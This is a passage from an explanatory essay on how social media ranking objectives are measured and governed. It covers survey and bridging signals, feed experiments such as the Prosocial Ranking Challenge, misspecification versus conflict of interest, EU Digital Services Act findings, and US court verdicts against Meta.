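*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) describes questionnaire answers as sparse but high-quality. The models that predict answers for other posts are often weak. One platform at the workshop reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. If both are normally distributed, choosing the post with the highest predicted answer out of ten improves the average answer by about 0.31 standard deviations (0.2 × 1.54), compared with 1.54 if the operator knew all ten answers. Several platforms also found that the same model worked better for some users and subjects than for others.

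Bad experiences are particularly hard to learn about. According to *USM* (2024), recommendation systems tend to weigh positive feedback more heavily because negative feedback is scarce. The paper proposes using surveys in the feed to find experiences people disliked.

People who answer may also differ from those who don't, a problem that *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias* examines in a large commercial system. Suppose half of a video's viewers liked it, and 4% of them answer the survey, compared with 2% of the rest. Two-thirds of the answers will then be favourable. Weighting can correct for known differences, such as age or how often someone uses the product. Correcting for people who stay silent because they disliked the video is much harder, since the operator never learns that they disliked it.

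The wording of the question and the response scale also affect the answers. Workshop participants had often found large differences between asking whether a post made someone angry and asking whether it would make other people angry. Because most people choose 4 or 5 on five-point scales, YouTube has used a scale that starts at "not good" and has four favourable options, up to "absolutely outstanding".

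An operator can also choose a survey question because it produces the answers the operator wants. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company asked users whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers correlated with its existing measures of misinformation. The question may have been a sensible way to find bad posts, but if the claim is true, the answers are poor evidence that users independently agreed with Facebook about which posts were bad.

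Even so, predicted answers can improve a ranking. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predicted "worth your time" answers to its ranking of political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. Several platforms told the workshop that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention, though others did not.

### Letting users change the ranking

Controls such as "see less like this" don't require the operator to guess what a user would have said, but few people use them. Most platforms at the workshop said that at most a few percent of people used any ranking control other than following accounts.

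Low use of a setting doesn't necessarily mean that people are happy with the default. An internal Meta document from 2021 reported that 0.72% of people hid the like counts on posts when they had to turn the setting on themselves, while 35% left it on when Meta turned it on for them. Prompts and more visible buttons can also increase use, and one platform reported raising participation up to tenfold.

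Rare feedback can still be useful if a model generalises from it. Facebook found in 2022 that people used negative reactions about 0.5% as often as positive ones. When it added predicted dislikes to the ranking, "worth your time" survey results rose by 3.3% and viral inflammatory content fell by 8% to 10%. But people also report or hide posts to hurt opponents, so some platforms limit how much these signals count or give less weight to users they don't trust.

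The workshop participants thought that language models might make controls more flexible, but doubted that people who rarely press a button would write whole sentences. Facebook's "Your algorithm" page will test whether they do. Facebook may get more responses by asking for reasons just after someone has rated a post, when the person has already decided to give feedback.

### Inferring value from one trusted signal

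Operators have a little feedback they trust and a huge number of clicks and replies they trust less. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021) proposed using one trusted signal, which they call an anchor, to work out how much the other signals reveal about value.

They tried the method on Twitter notifications that recommended tweets. Their anchor was a "See less often" button, and they assumed that users never press it on a notification they value.

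A simplified case shows the idea. Suppose people value half of all notifications and reply to 4% of them, but reply to only 0.5% of the notifications on which they press the button. If people who don't value a notification are equally likely to reply whether or not they press the button, 0.5% is also the reply rate for all unvalued notifications. Out of 1,000 notifications, the 500 unvalued ones would bring 2.5 replies and the whole set 40, so

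P(valued | reply) = 1 − (0.5 × 0.005) / 0.04 ≈ 0.94

If people click on 20% of all notifications but on 14% of those where they press the button, the same calculation gives 0.65 for a click. A reply is therefore stronger evidence of value than a click, and the operator learns this without choosing a weight for either.

This simple version failed on Twitter because people often clicked on a notification before deciding they wanted fewer like it. If they had clicked on 60% of the notifications for which they pressed the button, the formula would give −0.5, which is impossible for a probability. Nearly all of the results from the real data were negative.

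The full method allows for such links between actions:

1. The operator chooses an anchor and states how likely a person is to value an item after using it. For "See less often", the researchers set this to zero.
2. It draws a Bayesian network, a diagram of which events affect the chance of others. Here, pressing the button depends on value and on whether the person has seen, clicked or opened the notification.
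3. It assumes an overall share of valued items. The researchers used a half, and say that the choice mainly rescales the results.
4. It estimates how often people click and open with and without value. For this, the researchers compared notifications that Twitter's algorithm had chosen with others sent at random, and assumed that nobody valued the random ones.
5. It solves for how often every other action accompanies value, then calculates the probability that a person values an item given everything they did.

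That probability could replace a hand-written value function. The researchers fitted the model to three days of data, with these results.

| Action | Probability of value, without links from clicking and opening to the button | Probability of value, full model |
|---|---|---|
| Clicking the notification | 0.316 | 0.652 |
| Opening it from the phone's home screen | 0.442 | 0.685 |
| Watching a video | 0.254 | 0.772 |
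| Following a link | 0.320 | 0.836 |
| Replying | 0.570 | 0.932 |
| Staying more than 12 seconds | 0.245 | 0.948 |

The model also learned from combinations of actions, which a weighted sum of separate actions can't capture. A long stay in the app was strong evidence of value if the person had opened the notification from the home screen (0.906). It was much weaker evidence if they had clicked the notification in the notifications tab (0.641), since they were already using Twitter.

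The evidence that the method measures value is limited. Milli and colleagues judged the model mainly by whether its inferences looked reasonable, and they added the missing links after earlier results looked wrong. They don't report whether people were happier with notifications chosen this way.

The high score for replies is particularly worrying because, if people who reply in anger seldom press "See less often", the method will treat their quarrels as valued. An operator can't avoid this by using likes as the anchor, because Twitter users also liked tweets to bookmark them or to end a conversation. The method leaves an operator with fewer choices to make, but the choice of anchor then matters a great deal.

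### Rewarding approval across divides

A different approach is to look at who approves of a post. Ovadya and Thorburn (2023), in *Bridging Systems*, describe rankings designed to increase understanding and trust between groups that disagree. They regard some kinds of conflict as productive and don't want everyone to hold the same views. One signal they propose is diverse approval, which favours posts liked by people on both sides of a divide.

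The simplest way to calculate it is to take the lower of the two groups' approval rates.

| Post | Liked by left-wing users | Liked by right-wing users | Average | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 5% | 32.5% | 5% |
| B | 30% | 28% | 29% | **28%** |
| C | 4% | 70% | **37%** | 4% |

Ranking by average approval puts C first and B last. Ranking by the lower of the two groups' approval figures puts B first, because one group's enthusiasm can't make up for the other's dislike. A feed ranked by each person's predicted likes would show A to left-wing users and C to right-wing users.

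The score might favour a photograph of a sunset that both groups like over an accurate report that embarrasses one of them. The operator also has to decide which divide matters. On a city's housing forum, agreement between landlords and tenants may be more useful than agreement between political parties.

X's Community Notes, which lets users attach corrections to posts, already uses bridging by favouring notes that people who usually disagree both rate as helpful. Twitter's researchers found in 2022 that such notes got better ratings for helpfulness and did more to correct false beliefs. But the system ranks notes rather than the whole feed, and for notes, approval from both sides is a sensible sign of a fair correction.

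### Testing alternative feeds

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) report the largest test of such ideas on ordinary feeds, which they ran around the 2024 US election. They held a competition for new ranking algorithms, chose three entries and added two of their own. From September 2024 to February 2025, a browser extension used these five algorithms to change what people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X. The experiment randomly assigned each of its 9,386 participants to one of the five or to the platforms' usual rankings.

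The main outcome was affective polarisation, meaning how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other.

| Algorithm | What it did | Change in polarisation index |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as curiosity and compassion | Not statistically significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moved down insults, outrage and similar content | −0.042 SD |
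| Challenging Stereotypes | Added posts in which political figures or groups defied expectations | Not statistically significant |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with others likely to interest both parties | Not statistically significant |
| Add News | Added relevant news from 95 credible sources | −0.044 SD |

Across all five, the index fell by 0.027 SD. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a randomly chosen person with a changed feed would be less polarised than a randomly chosen person with the usual one about 50.8% of the time. The gap between people's ratings of the two parties fell by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. Trust in other people rose by 1.7 points, but the changed feeds had no significant effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy for the other party or support for political violence.

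With ten main outcomes, one marginal result could easily be luck, but all five estimates pointed in the same direction, which is more convincing. Stray and colleagues expect the effect to be larger if a platform adopted one of the algorithms, partly because the extension couldn't change feeds on phones.

The results support bridging itself less strongly. Of the five algorithms, Diverse Approval is the closest to the score in the table of posts A, B and C, and its effect was not significant. The two algorithms with significant effects also ranked hostile posts lower or added news. However, the experiment was too small to show that any of the five worked better than another.

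Other evidence also suggests reducing hostile content helps. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024), a preprint of a paper published in Science in 2025, reports a ten-day study of 1,256 X users. A language model scored each political post on eight signs of partisan hostility and undemocratic attitudes, such as support for political violence. Posts with at least four signs made up about 10.6% of participants' feeds.

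For some people, the extension moved these posts far down the feed and cut exposure by 91.2%. After a week, they felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale than the comparison group. For others, it added such posts, and their feelings cooled by 2.48 degrees. The 2.11 degrees aren't quite comparable with the Challenge's 1.5 points, which also include changes in how people felt about their own party.

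A Bluesky experiment led by William Brady found less effect on hostility. It assigned 2,000 American partisans to one of three feeds for eight weeks: an engagement feed, a newest-first feed, or a "diversified extremity" feed that gave less weight to extreme political users. The diversified feed showed about 6% to 7% less hostile, moralised and emotional content than the engagement feed. It gave people a more accurate idea of what others considered acceptable, but did not significantly change how much they disliked the other party. Northwestern University's *Researchers found that diversifying social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026) reports the reduction in toxic and emotional political content, and the details come from a set of research notes on the paper, *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*.

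The reduction in Brady's experiment was much smaller than the 91.2% in Piccardi's, which may explain the difference. It may also be that correcting people's beliefs about social norms doesn't make them like their opponents.

### Treating the objective as provisional

An operator can also plan for its objective to be wrong, most simply by revising it regularly. Milli and colleagues point out that when Twitter began to play videos automatically, watching one presumably became weaker evidence of interest. With their method, an operator could keep the same anchor and re-estimate everything else from new data. Operators often revise deployed rankings, as Facebook did with its emoji weights and X with its published weights. Like retraining, however, revision needs evidence beyond the measure already in use.

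Hard constraints replace some of the trade-offs in a weighted sum with rules. Facebook's billion-point posts stayed at the top of the feed even when their scores were halved, but a rule excluding them would have worked at any score. X filters out posts from blocked authors, and the UK liver scheme puts the most urgent patients ahead of everyone ranked by benefit. In the Challenge, Add News capped news at 15% of a feed.

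The disadvantage is that a constraint can turn a small classifier error into a complete exclusion. With a toxicity cut-off of 0.80, the system removes a valuable post scored at 0.81 but keeps a worthless one scored at 0.79. Constraints therefore work best for harms that no amount of engagement should offset, and with measures the operator trusts near the cut-off.

Inverse reward design, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017, treats a formula as evidence of what its designer wants in the situations the designer had in mind. Suppose two formulas both rank a set of test posts as the operator intended, but none of the posts is a donation appeal. When one arrives, the first formula gives it 0.9 and the second −2. A cautious system would place it below an ordinary post that both formulas score at 0.5, or ask the operator what to do. The original tests used simulated robots,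 and the published descriptions of X's, Facebook's and LinkedIn's feeds don't mention the method. The method could make a feed too conservative, because new kinds of post would start at a disadvantage.

Operators can also limit how strongly a system optimises. In the earlier example with rare, huge errors on bad posts, always choosing the top-scoring post among 10,000 candidates gave an average value of −2.00. Choosing at random from the top 100 would give about 2.2, because only about ten of those posts would be there because of scoring errors. If every score were accurate, though, the random choice would give about 2.7, compared with 3.9 for the top post. Some platforms apply a milder limit by capping the influence of reports and other controls.

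### What the alternatives cost

The drawback an operator is most likely to notice is that people use its platform less. In the Challenge, participants spent 22 seconds less per day on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. The increase suggests that X's usual ranking wasn't getting as much use as it could, so an operator can't assume that every ranking that is better for society will reduce use. However, the extension measured use only on computers, so some of the extra time on X could have shifted from phones.

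Diverse Approval, again the exception, significantly reduced time on X, while the estimates for the other four algorithms were positive. The paper concludes that bridging needn't conflict with an engagement-driven business, but that conclusion depends mainly on those four, and Diverse Approval is the closest to pure bridging.

When Piccardi and colleagues reduced hostile posts, they found no significant change in engagement. People reshared 0.46% of posts, compared with 0.74% in the comparison group. A drop of that size would matter to X, but the study was too small to distinguish it from chance.

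Stray and colleagues also found that users' reported experiences of the platforms worsened by 0.038 SD on average, slightly more than polarisation improved. Most of this decline came from the Add News and Challenging Stereotypes algorithms. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the team's Prosocial Ranking Challenge article, suggests that more news about the other side may be depressing, or that the algorithms needed more testing with users. The decline may be avoidable, since the Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic algorithm reduced polarisation almost as much as Add News without a significant decline in experience.

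On Bluesky, the redesigned feed maintained or improved people's overall enjoyment, even though they rated its individual posts as slightly less enjoyable. An operator that asked only about individual posts could have rejected a feed that people liked at least as much.

### Every new objective is another proxy

The experiments give some support to the objection that these methods only replace one proxy with another. *Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form* (Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen, 2026) compared several rankings in a small artificial feed. About 500 Americans, half liberal and half conservative, voted on 72 short posts. Another 1,000 then gave their opinions on six topics before and after seeing three of the posts.

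The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users* reports that participants who saw posts approved by their own political side rated them as more insightful, but ended up with more polarised and less accurate beliefs than any other group. An operator that ranked by the survey question "Was this insightful?" might therefore have chosen the feed that informed people worst. The Twitter timeline built from stated preferences had a similar problem, because it became more pleasant partly by leaving out the other side.

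Bridging and "intelligence-based" ranking both did better in this experiment, but only for some topics. Intelligence-based ranking favours posts expected to make people's combined judgements more accurate. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (2026), it worked best for questions with an objectively correct answer. It gives an operator little help with a dispute over religion, and results from three posts may not carry over to a daily feed.

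Polarisation fell in the Challenge because participants felt warmer towards the other party and cooler towards their own. Someone who values party loyalty might not count the second change as a benefit.

The objection is right, but an imperfect proxy can still be much better than the one it replaces, as the health-care software showed. Survey answers, reports and approval from opponents have different weaknesses, so a post that does well on all of them is a safer choice than one that does well only on clicks. An operator can also leave one measure out of the formula and use it to check the results. If predicted satisfaction keeps rising while the omitted measure falls, the formula is probably favouring posts that score well without serving the operator's aim.

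It's harder to know how these objectives would hold up once publishers started writing for them. Like the tests of chronological feeds, these experiments changed only what some readers saw. Stray and colleagues expect wide adoption to encourage politicians and journalists to be more constructive. Politicians and journalists could also learn to add compassionate phrases to angry posts because a classifier rewards them. Some members of the team are now building feeds that Bluesky users will be able to choose, but publishers will have little reason to adapt unless many people use them.

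## Is the system failing its operator, or doing what the operator wants?

Surveys, anchor signals and bridging scores can help an operator that wants to serve people better than its current formula does. They help much less if the formula already gives the operator what it wants and the harm falls on other people.

Suppose a video app keeps teenagers watching until two in the morning. Its operator may have wanted satisfied viewers and used viewing time as a poor proxy for satisfaction, which is misspecification. Or it may have wanted the viewing time itself, because longer sessions carry more advertisements, which is a conflict of interest between the operator and its users. The app's formula and its effect on teenagers could be the same in both cases.

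The two cases need different remedies, though. A change to the ranking might spare users $30 million of harm a year. If it would also earn the operator $5 million through better retention, showing the operator the evidence is enough. If it would cost the operator $10 million in lost advertising, the evidence gives the operator no financial reason to act. Better measurement could even make things worse by helping the operator find more of the videos that keep people up.

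In that situation, someone has to change the operator's incentives or forbid the practice. Making the operator pay for the harm works only if the operator expects to pay. With a one-in-five chance of paying $30 million, the expected cost is $6 million, so the operator still does better by keeping its formula. At those odds, the award would have to exceed $50 million for the operator to do better by changing it.

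### Whose objective counts?

An AI system is aligned if it acts on people's intentions or values. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) argues that nobody can judge whether a system is aligned without saying which people. LaCroix borrows a framework from economics in which a principal delegates a task to an agent, as a company's owners do when they hire a manager. Here the AI system is the agent, and the principals are the people whose aims or interests it should serve.

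LaCroix separates three sources of misalignment and suggests institutions that could deal with each. The feed examples in the table are illustrations.

| Source | What goes wrong | Example in a feed | Institutions that could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives | The proxy misses the principal's real aim | The formula counts an angry reply as enjoyment | Review boards, standards, liability |
| Information | People can't check what the system does | Users can't see why a video appeared | Audits, transparency rules, incident reports |
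| Principals | The system serves some people at others' expense | Longer sessions raise revenue and cost users sleep | Public consultation, representation of those affected |

A company could write a formula that captures its goals perfectly, publish it in full, and still run a system that serves the company at the public's expense. LaCroix therefore treats alignment as a governance problem that engineering alone can't solve.

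LaCroix divides principals into "shareholders", who include everyone involved in making, running, profiting from or using a system, and "stakeholders", who include everyone it affects. He expects the most serious misalignment where these are different people. Predictive policing fits this well, because police forces use the software and residents of heavily policed neighbourhoods live with the results. Social media feeds fit less well, because a teenager on Instagram both uses the system and is affected by it. The conflict that regulators allege is therefore partly among "shareholders", between a company and its users.

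LaCroix also claims that nobody can measure misalignment for sufficiently complex objectives, because a reliable measure of the gap could serve as a better proxy. That seems too strong, since a measure can be too slow and expensive for ranking but good enough for an audit. For example, careful yearly interviews with 5,000 users might show that a feed leaves many of them worse off, even though the operator couldn't use interviews to score millions of videos a day.

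### Telling the two faults apart

On one view, this distinction no longer applies once the operator knows about the harm, because a company that keeps a metric after learning what it does has decided that the metric is worth the harm, whatever the company intended at the start.

This is persuasive when the people who set the metric have seen good evidence and could easily change it. But a large company doesn't know things the way a person does. A data scientist may have found the harm and written a memo that the executives never read, or read and doubted. The executives may also have kept the metric out of inertia.

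Internal documents can show what the operator was trying to increase and who had heard about the harm. Lawyers and leakers pick the most damaging ones, so they need careful reading. How the operator responds to evidence of harm is often more informative. The health-care manufacturer described earlier repeated the researchers' analysis and helped to replace its cost label, as one would expect of a company that had made a mistake. What the operator would have lost by changing the system also matters.

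| Once it knows of the harm, the operator | If the change would cost it little | If the change would cost it a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Makes the change | The old objective was probably a mistake | The operator cares about the harm, or fears the consequences of ignoring it |
| Declines | Probably disbelief, inertia or teams protecting their own numbers | Probably a conflict of interest |

Facebook seems to have resisted changes to its ranking system for two reasons. It took a long time to cut the points for angry reactions to zero, which looks like inertia, because the cut didn't reduce people's activity. Zuckerberg was also unwilling to accept a material drop in the company's interaction metric. That looks more like a conflict of interest, unless he believed the metric measured what users valued.

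An outsider with records of several decisions could estimate how much an operator cares about a harm. Suppose the operator launches a change that cuts harmful views by 10% and viewing time by 0.1%, but rejects one that cuts harmful views by 10% and viewing time by 0.5%. If the changes were otherwise the same, the operator is willing to give up at least 0.1% of viewing time for that reduction in harm, but less than 0.5%.

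### What the Digital Services Act requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act has four articles that bear directly on ranking. It calls ranking systems "recommender systems".

- Article 27 requires all but the smallest online platforms to set out the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions. They have to give the most significant criteria, the reasons for their relative importance, and any options users have for changing them.
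- Article 34 requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the systemic risks of their services at least once a year. These include risks to minors and to people's physical and mental well-being, and the assessment has to consider how the recommender system contributes.
- Article 35 requires those platforms to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks, which may include changing the recommender system.
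- Article 38 requires them to offer at least one version of each recommender system that doesn't rely on profiling, meaning the automated use of personal data to predict things such as someone's interests.

None of these articles prescribes an objective. A feed without profiling could still rank by engagement, for example by showing everyone the country's most-watched videos. Articles 34 and 35 can affect the objective indirectly, and they do not require proof of motive. A platform has to deal with a serious risk whether it chose the proxy that caused it carelessly or for profit.

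### Can an outsider work out the objective?

Article 27 gives outsiders less information than they would need. A video app might disclose that its main parameters are, in order of importance, predicted viewing time, predicted likes and predicted taps on "not interested". Very different formulas would fit this description. In the table, all three predictions range from 0 to 1.

| Video | Viewing time | Like | Not interested | Score with weights (1, 0.3, −0.1) | Score with weights (1, 0.9, −0.8) |
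|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme dieting | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.6 | **0.87** | 0.51 |
| Cookery | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.61 | **0.78** |

The disclosure is accurate for both formulas, but under the first, the app recommends the dieting video despite a 60% predicted chance that the viewer will reject it. The operator also has to explain why viewing time matters most, and could say for either formula that people watch what they enjoy.

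Publishing the exact weights, as X has done, would show which formula the app uses. To learn why the operator chose that formula, an outsider would also need the test results and the decisions that followed.

Regulators can demand such information, but independent researchers have struggled to get even much more limited data. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok and Meta had failed to give researchers adequate access to data, according to EUobserver's *TikTok and Meta breaching the DSA, EU Commission finds*. At least for TikTok, that part of the investigation concerned public data, which can show what a feed promotes but not which changes the company rejected.

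### The Commission's findings on TikTok and Meta

In 2026 the Commission issued three sets of preliminary findings on how feeds hold people's attention, each more specific about the ranking than the last.

| Finding | Complaint about features | Complaint about the recommender system |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok, February | Infinite scroll, autoplay and push notifications encourage compulsive use | It is "highly personalised", and TikTok should adapt it |
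| Facebook and Instagram, July | Much the same | Meta should make it "less engagement-oriented" |
| TikTok, 6 November | Controls such as "not interested" may not change the feed | Viewing time outweighs what users say they want, and TikTok should stop using it as a signal |

The February findings mostly concerned how videos reach people rather than how TikTok chooses them, but they also addressed what TikTok knew. According to IT-Online's *European Commission calls out TikTok's 'addictive' algorithm* (2026), the Commission said the company's risk assessment disregarded how long minors used the app at night and how often people opened it.

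In *Facebook and Instagram's 'addictive design' may violate European law, EU Commission finds*, Duffy reports a similar complaint that Meta disregarded information about teenagers' use at night. The demand for a "less engagement-oriented" recommender system is a criticism of the objective itself, but it is vague. Meta could meet it by halving the weight on comments, adding survey answers, or demoting one kind of video.

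According to the November findings, when someone repeatedly watches or likes weight-loss videos, TikTok's system treats this as interest and recommends more, which may worsen an eating disorder. The Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed under scrutiny* reports that the Commission found TikTok's efforts to vary the feed insufficient. The Commission also wants TikTok to rely more on explicit preferences and to test the algorithm regularly.

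Taken alone, the loop looks like misspecification, because watching is a poor proxy for interest when people watch compulsively. It is harder to tell whether the low weight on users' explicit choices is a mistake or what TikTok wants. TikTok may have found that people tap "not interested" carelessly, or that obeying the button reduces viewing. Any tests TikTok has run of a stronger button could help settle this, but the published accounts of the findings don't mention such tests.

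Dropping viewing time as a signal might also change less than it seems. If TikTok still judged new versions of its ranking by total time spent, its engineers could reach much the same result by rewarding finished videos. Removing a feature has a similar limit. In the potato-chip model described earlier, a pause that cut the pull of the next video from 0.9 to 0.8 would reduce unwanted viewing from 9 items to 4, but an operator that still wanted long sessions would then have a reason to look for more tempting videos.

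TikTok disputes the Commission's account of how its system works. Engadget's *The EU accuses TikTok's 'rabbit hole' algorithm of breaching its content rules* quotes the company as calling the statements "fundamentally inaccurate" and saying that users have "direct and intuitive control". Meta replied in July that the findings overlooked its Teen Accounts, which let parents block Instagram at night and cap use at 15 minutes a day. That answers the complaint about features better than the complaint about the objective, because a parental time limit doesn't change what the ranking rewards.

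All three sets of findings were still preliminary in early November 2026. The companies can reply before the Commission decides whether they broke the law, and a fine can reach 6% of worldwide annual turnover. Duffy estimates that the maximum could be more than $12 billion for Meta.

### The two American verdicts

Juries in New Mexico and Los Angeles found against Meta a day apart in March 2026. The legal grounds were narrower than Duffy suggests in describing both as rulings that Meta intentionally addicted and harmed young users.

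In Los Angeles, a 20-year-old woman said she had become addicted to social media as a child and that it had worsened her mental health. A jury found that negligence by Meta and by Google's YouTube was a substantial factor in the harm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). It awarded $3 million in compensation and recommended $3 million in punitive damages. Negligence means a failure to take reasonable care, so that finding is compatible with a system that failed its operator or one that did what its operator wanted. California reserves punitive damages for malice, oppression or fraud, which suggests that the jurors saw more than a careless choice of metric.

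The plaintiff's case focused on features such as infinite scroll and autoplay. Her lawyers also listed recommendations and notifications, according to Legal Reader's *Judge Refuses New Trial for Meta, Google Case*. Judge Carolyn Kuhl told jurors not to base their decision on the content of posts, and later found substantial evidence that Instagram's design caused harm independently of that content. The verdict is therefore relevant to products built to hold attention, but jurors didn't have to decide what the value function rewarded.

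The New Mexico verdict bears less directly on ranking. KANW's *New Mexico judge orders Meta to pay $567M* (2026) reports that the jury found Meta had broken the state's Unfair Practices Act by misleading the public about the risks to young users, and ordered it to pay $375 million. Education Week's *Judge Orders Meta to Build New Child Safeguards* (2026) adds that jurors found the company had knowingly harmed children's mental health. That finding is evidence about what Meta knew, which helps tell the faults apart, but it doesn't show that Meta designed its ranking to cause the harm.

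Meta says that teenagers' mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app". If Meta's platforms didn't cause the harm, there is no need to ask which fault produced it. Meta and Google also argue that the Los Angeles claim should have been barred by Section 230, a federal law that generally protects internet companies from liability for what users post.

Judge Kuhl refused a new trial in June. Meta appealed in July, and Google said YouTube would appeal too. Meta also said it would appeal the New Mexico verdict. Meta has since lost a third jury verdict, in a separate New Mexico case about data privacy and hate speech. A judge imposed a $25 billion penalty in that case in October, which Meta said it would appeal, according to The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026). At the end of October, Meta settled with the second of two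 teenagers whose claims were about to go to trial in Los Angeles, leaving Snap as the only defendant.

### Why the New Mexico court left the algorithm alone

After the first New Mexico verdict, Judge Bryan Biedscheid heard a second phase of the case without a jury. In August he ruled that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance and ordered the company to pay another $567 million. *Meta ordered to pay $567 million in New Mexico* (Hay, Knauth and Novak Jones, 2026) quotes him comparing the harm to factory pollution, because families, schools, hospitals and the police bear much of the burden. His comparison describes a conflict of interest, in which some of the harm a business causes falls on other people.

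Yet the judge ordered no change to the ranking. According to KANW's *New Mexico attorney general lauds ‘historic’ victory over Meta despite antiquated laws* (2026), he repeatedly cited Section 230 and the First Amendment as reasons he couldn't change the algorithm, infinite scroll or autoplay. rawveg (2026), in *Meta Pays 567 Million Dollars*, finds this odd because the judge had concluded that the design contributed to the harm. Meta owes the same amount whether or not it changes its ranking, so the payment affects its incentives mainly through the prospect of more lawsuits.

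That prospect could matter. Legal Reader counts more than 3,300 related cases in California's state courts. If each ended in a $6 million award, which is very unlikely, the total would be about $20 billion, spread across several companies.

Critics think courts should stay out of these decisions. Techdirt's *New Mexico Judge Appoints Himself Meta's New Product Manager* (2026) makes this objection in its title. Brown (2026) argues in *A Jury Hit Meta With a $375 Million Verdict* that claims about design are really claims about speech, because teenagers return for the content.

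Brown's argument is stronger against changing a recommender system than against removing infinite scroll, because ranking is a choice about which speech people see, while infinite scroll works the same way whatever the posts contain. Still, a rule against rewarding viewing time needn't favour any opinion, so it would interfere with speech less than an order to demote particular subjects.

Biedscheid ordered a limit of 90 hours a month, about three hours a day, for users under 18 in New Mexico. Meta has no deadline for introducing it. A limit like this can affect the objective without changing the formula, because the operator gains nothing from tempting a teenager to stay once the time has run out, though its incentives are unchanged until then.

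### What Meta's settlement suggests about its incentives

The states' own case came closer to accusing Meta of choosing a harmful objective. In 2023, they alleged that its algorithms deliberately pushed users into "rabbit holes" to maximise engagement, and that the company knew its features were addictive (The Roanoke Star, *Miyares Joins 41 Attorney's General in Legal Action Against Meta*, 2023).

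Meta settled with 52 attorneys general for up to $17.1 billion within ten days of the start of a trial in August 2026. Bansal and Hendrix (2026) report in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* that the company denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing. Users under 18 will have a default two-hour limit that only a parent can lift, and the option of a feed without personalised ranking. The time limit will probably affect more people than the feed option, because few users change default settings.

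Some of the settlement's terms depend on Meta's competitors. If YouTube, TikTok and Snap accept similar steps, the two-hour limit falls to one hour and Meta pays more. NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) describes this arrangement as an apparent attempt to reduce the competitive harm to Meta if they refuse.

The terms suggest that Meta expects the limits to hurt its business, which fits a conflict of interest better than a mistake. If shorter sessions made its products more valuable to the company, it would have had a reason to introduce them without waiting for its rivals. But the terms are weak evidence, because a company that had simply chosen a bad proxy would also want its rivals to follow the same rules. Internal tests that compared time spent with harm to teenagers would be much better evidence of how much harm Meta had been willing to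 accept in exchange for longer use. An independent auditor will have broad access to information at Meta and may communicate with the attorneys general.
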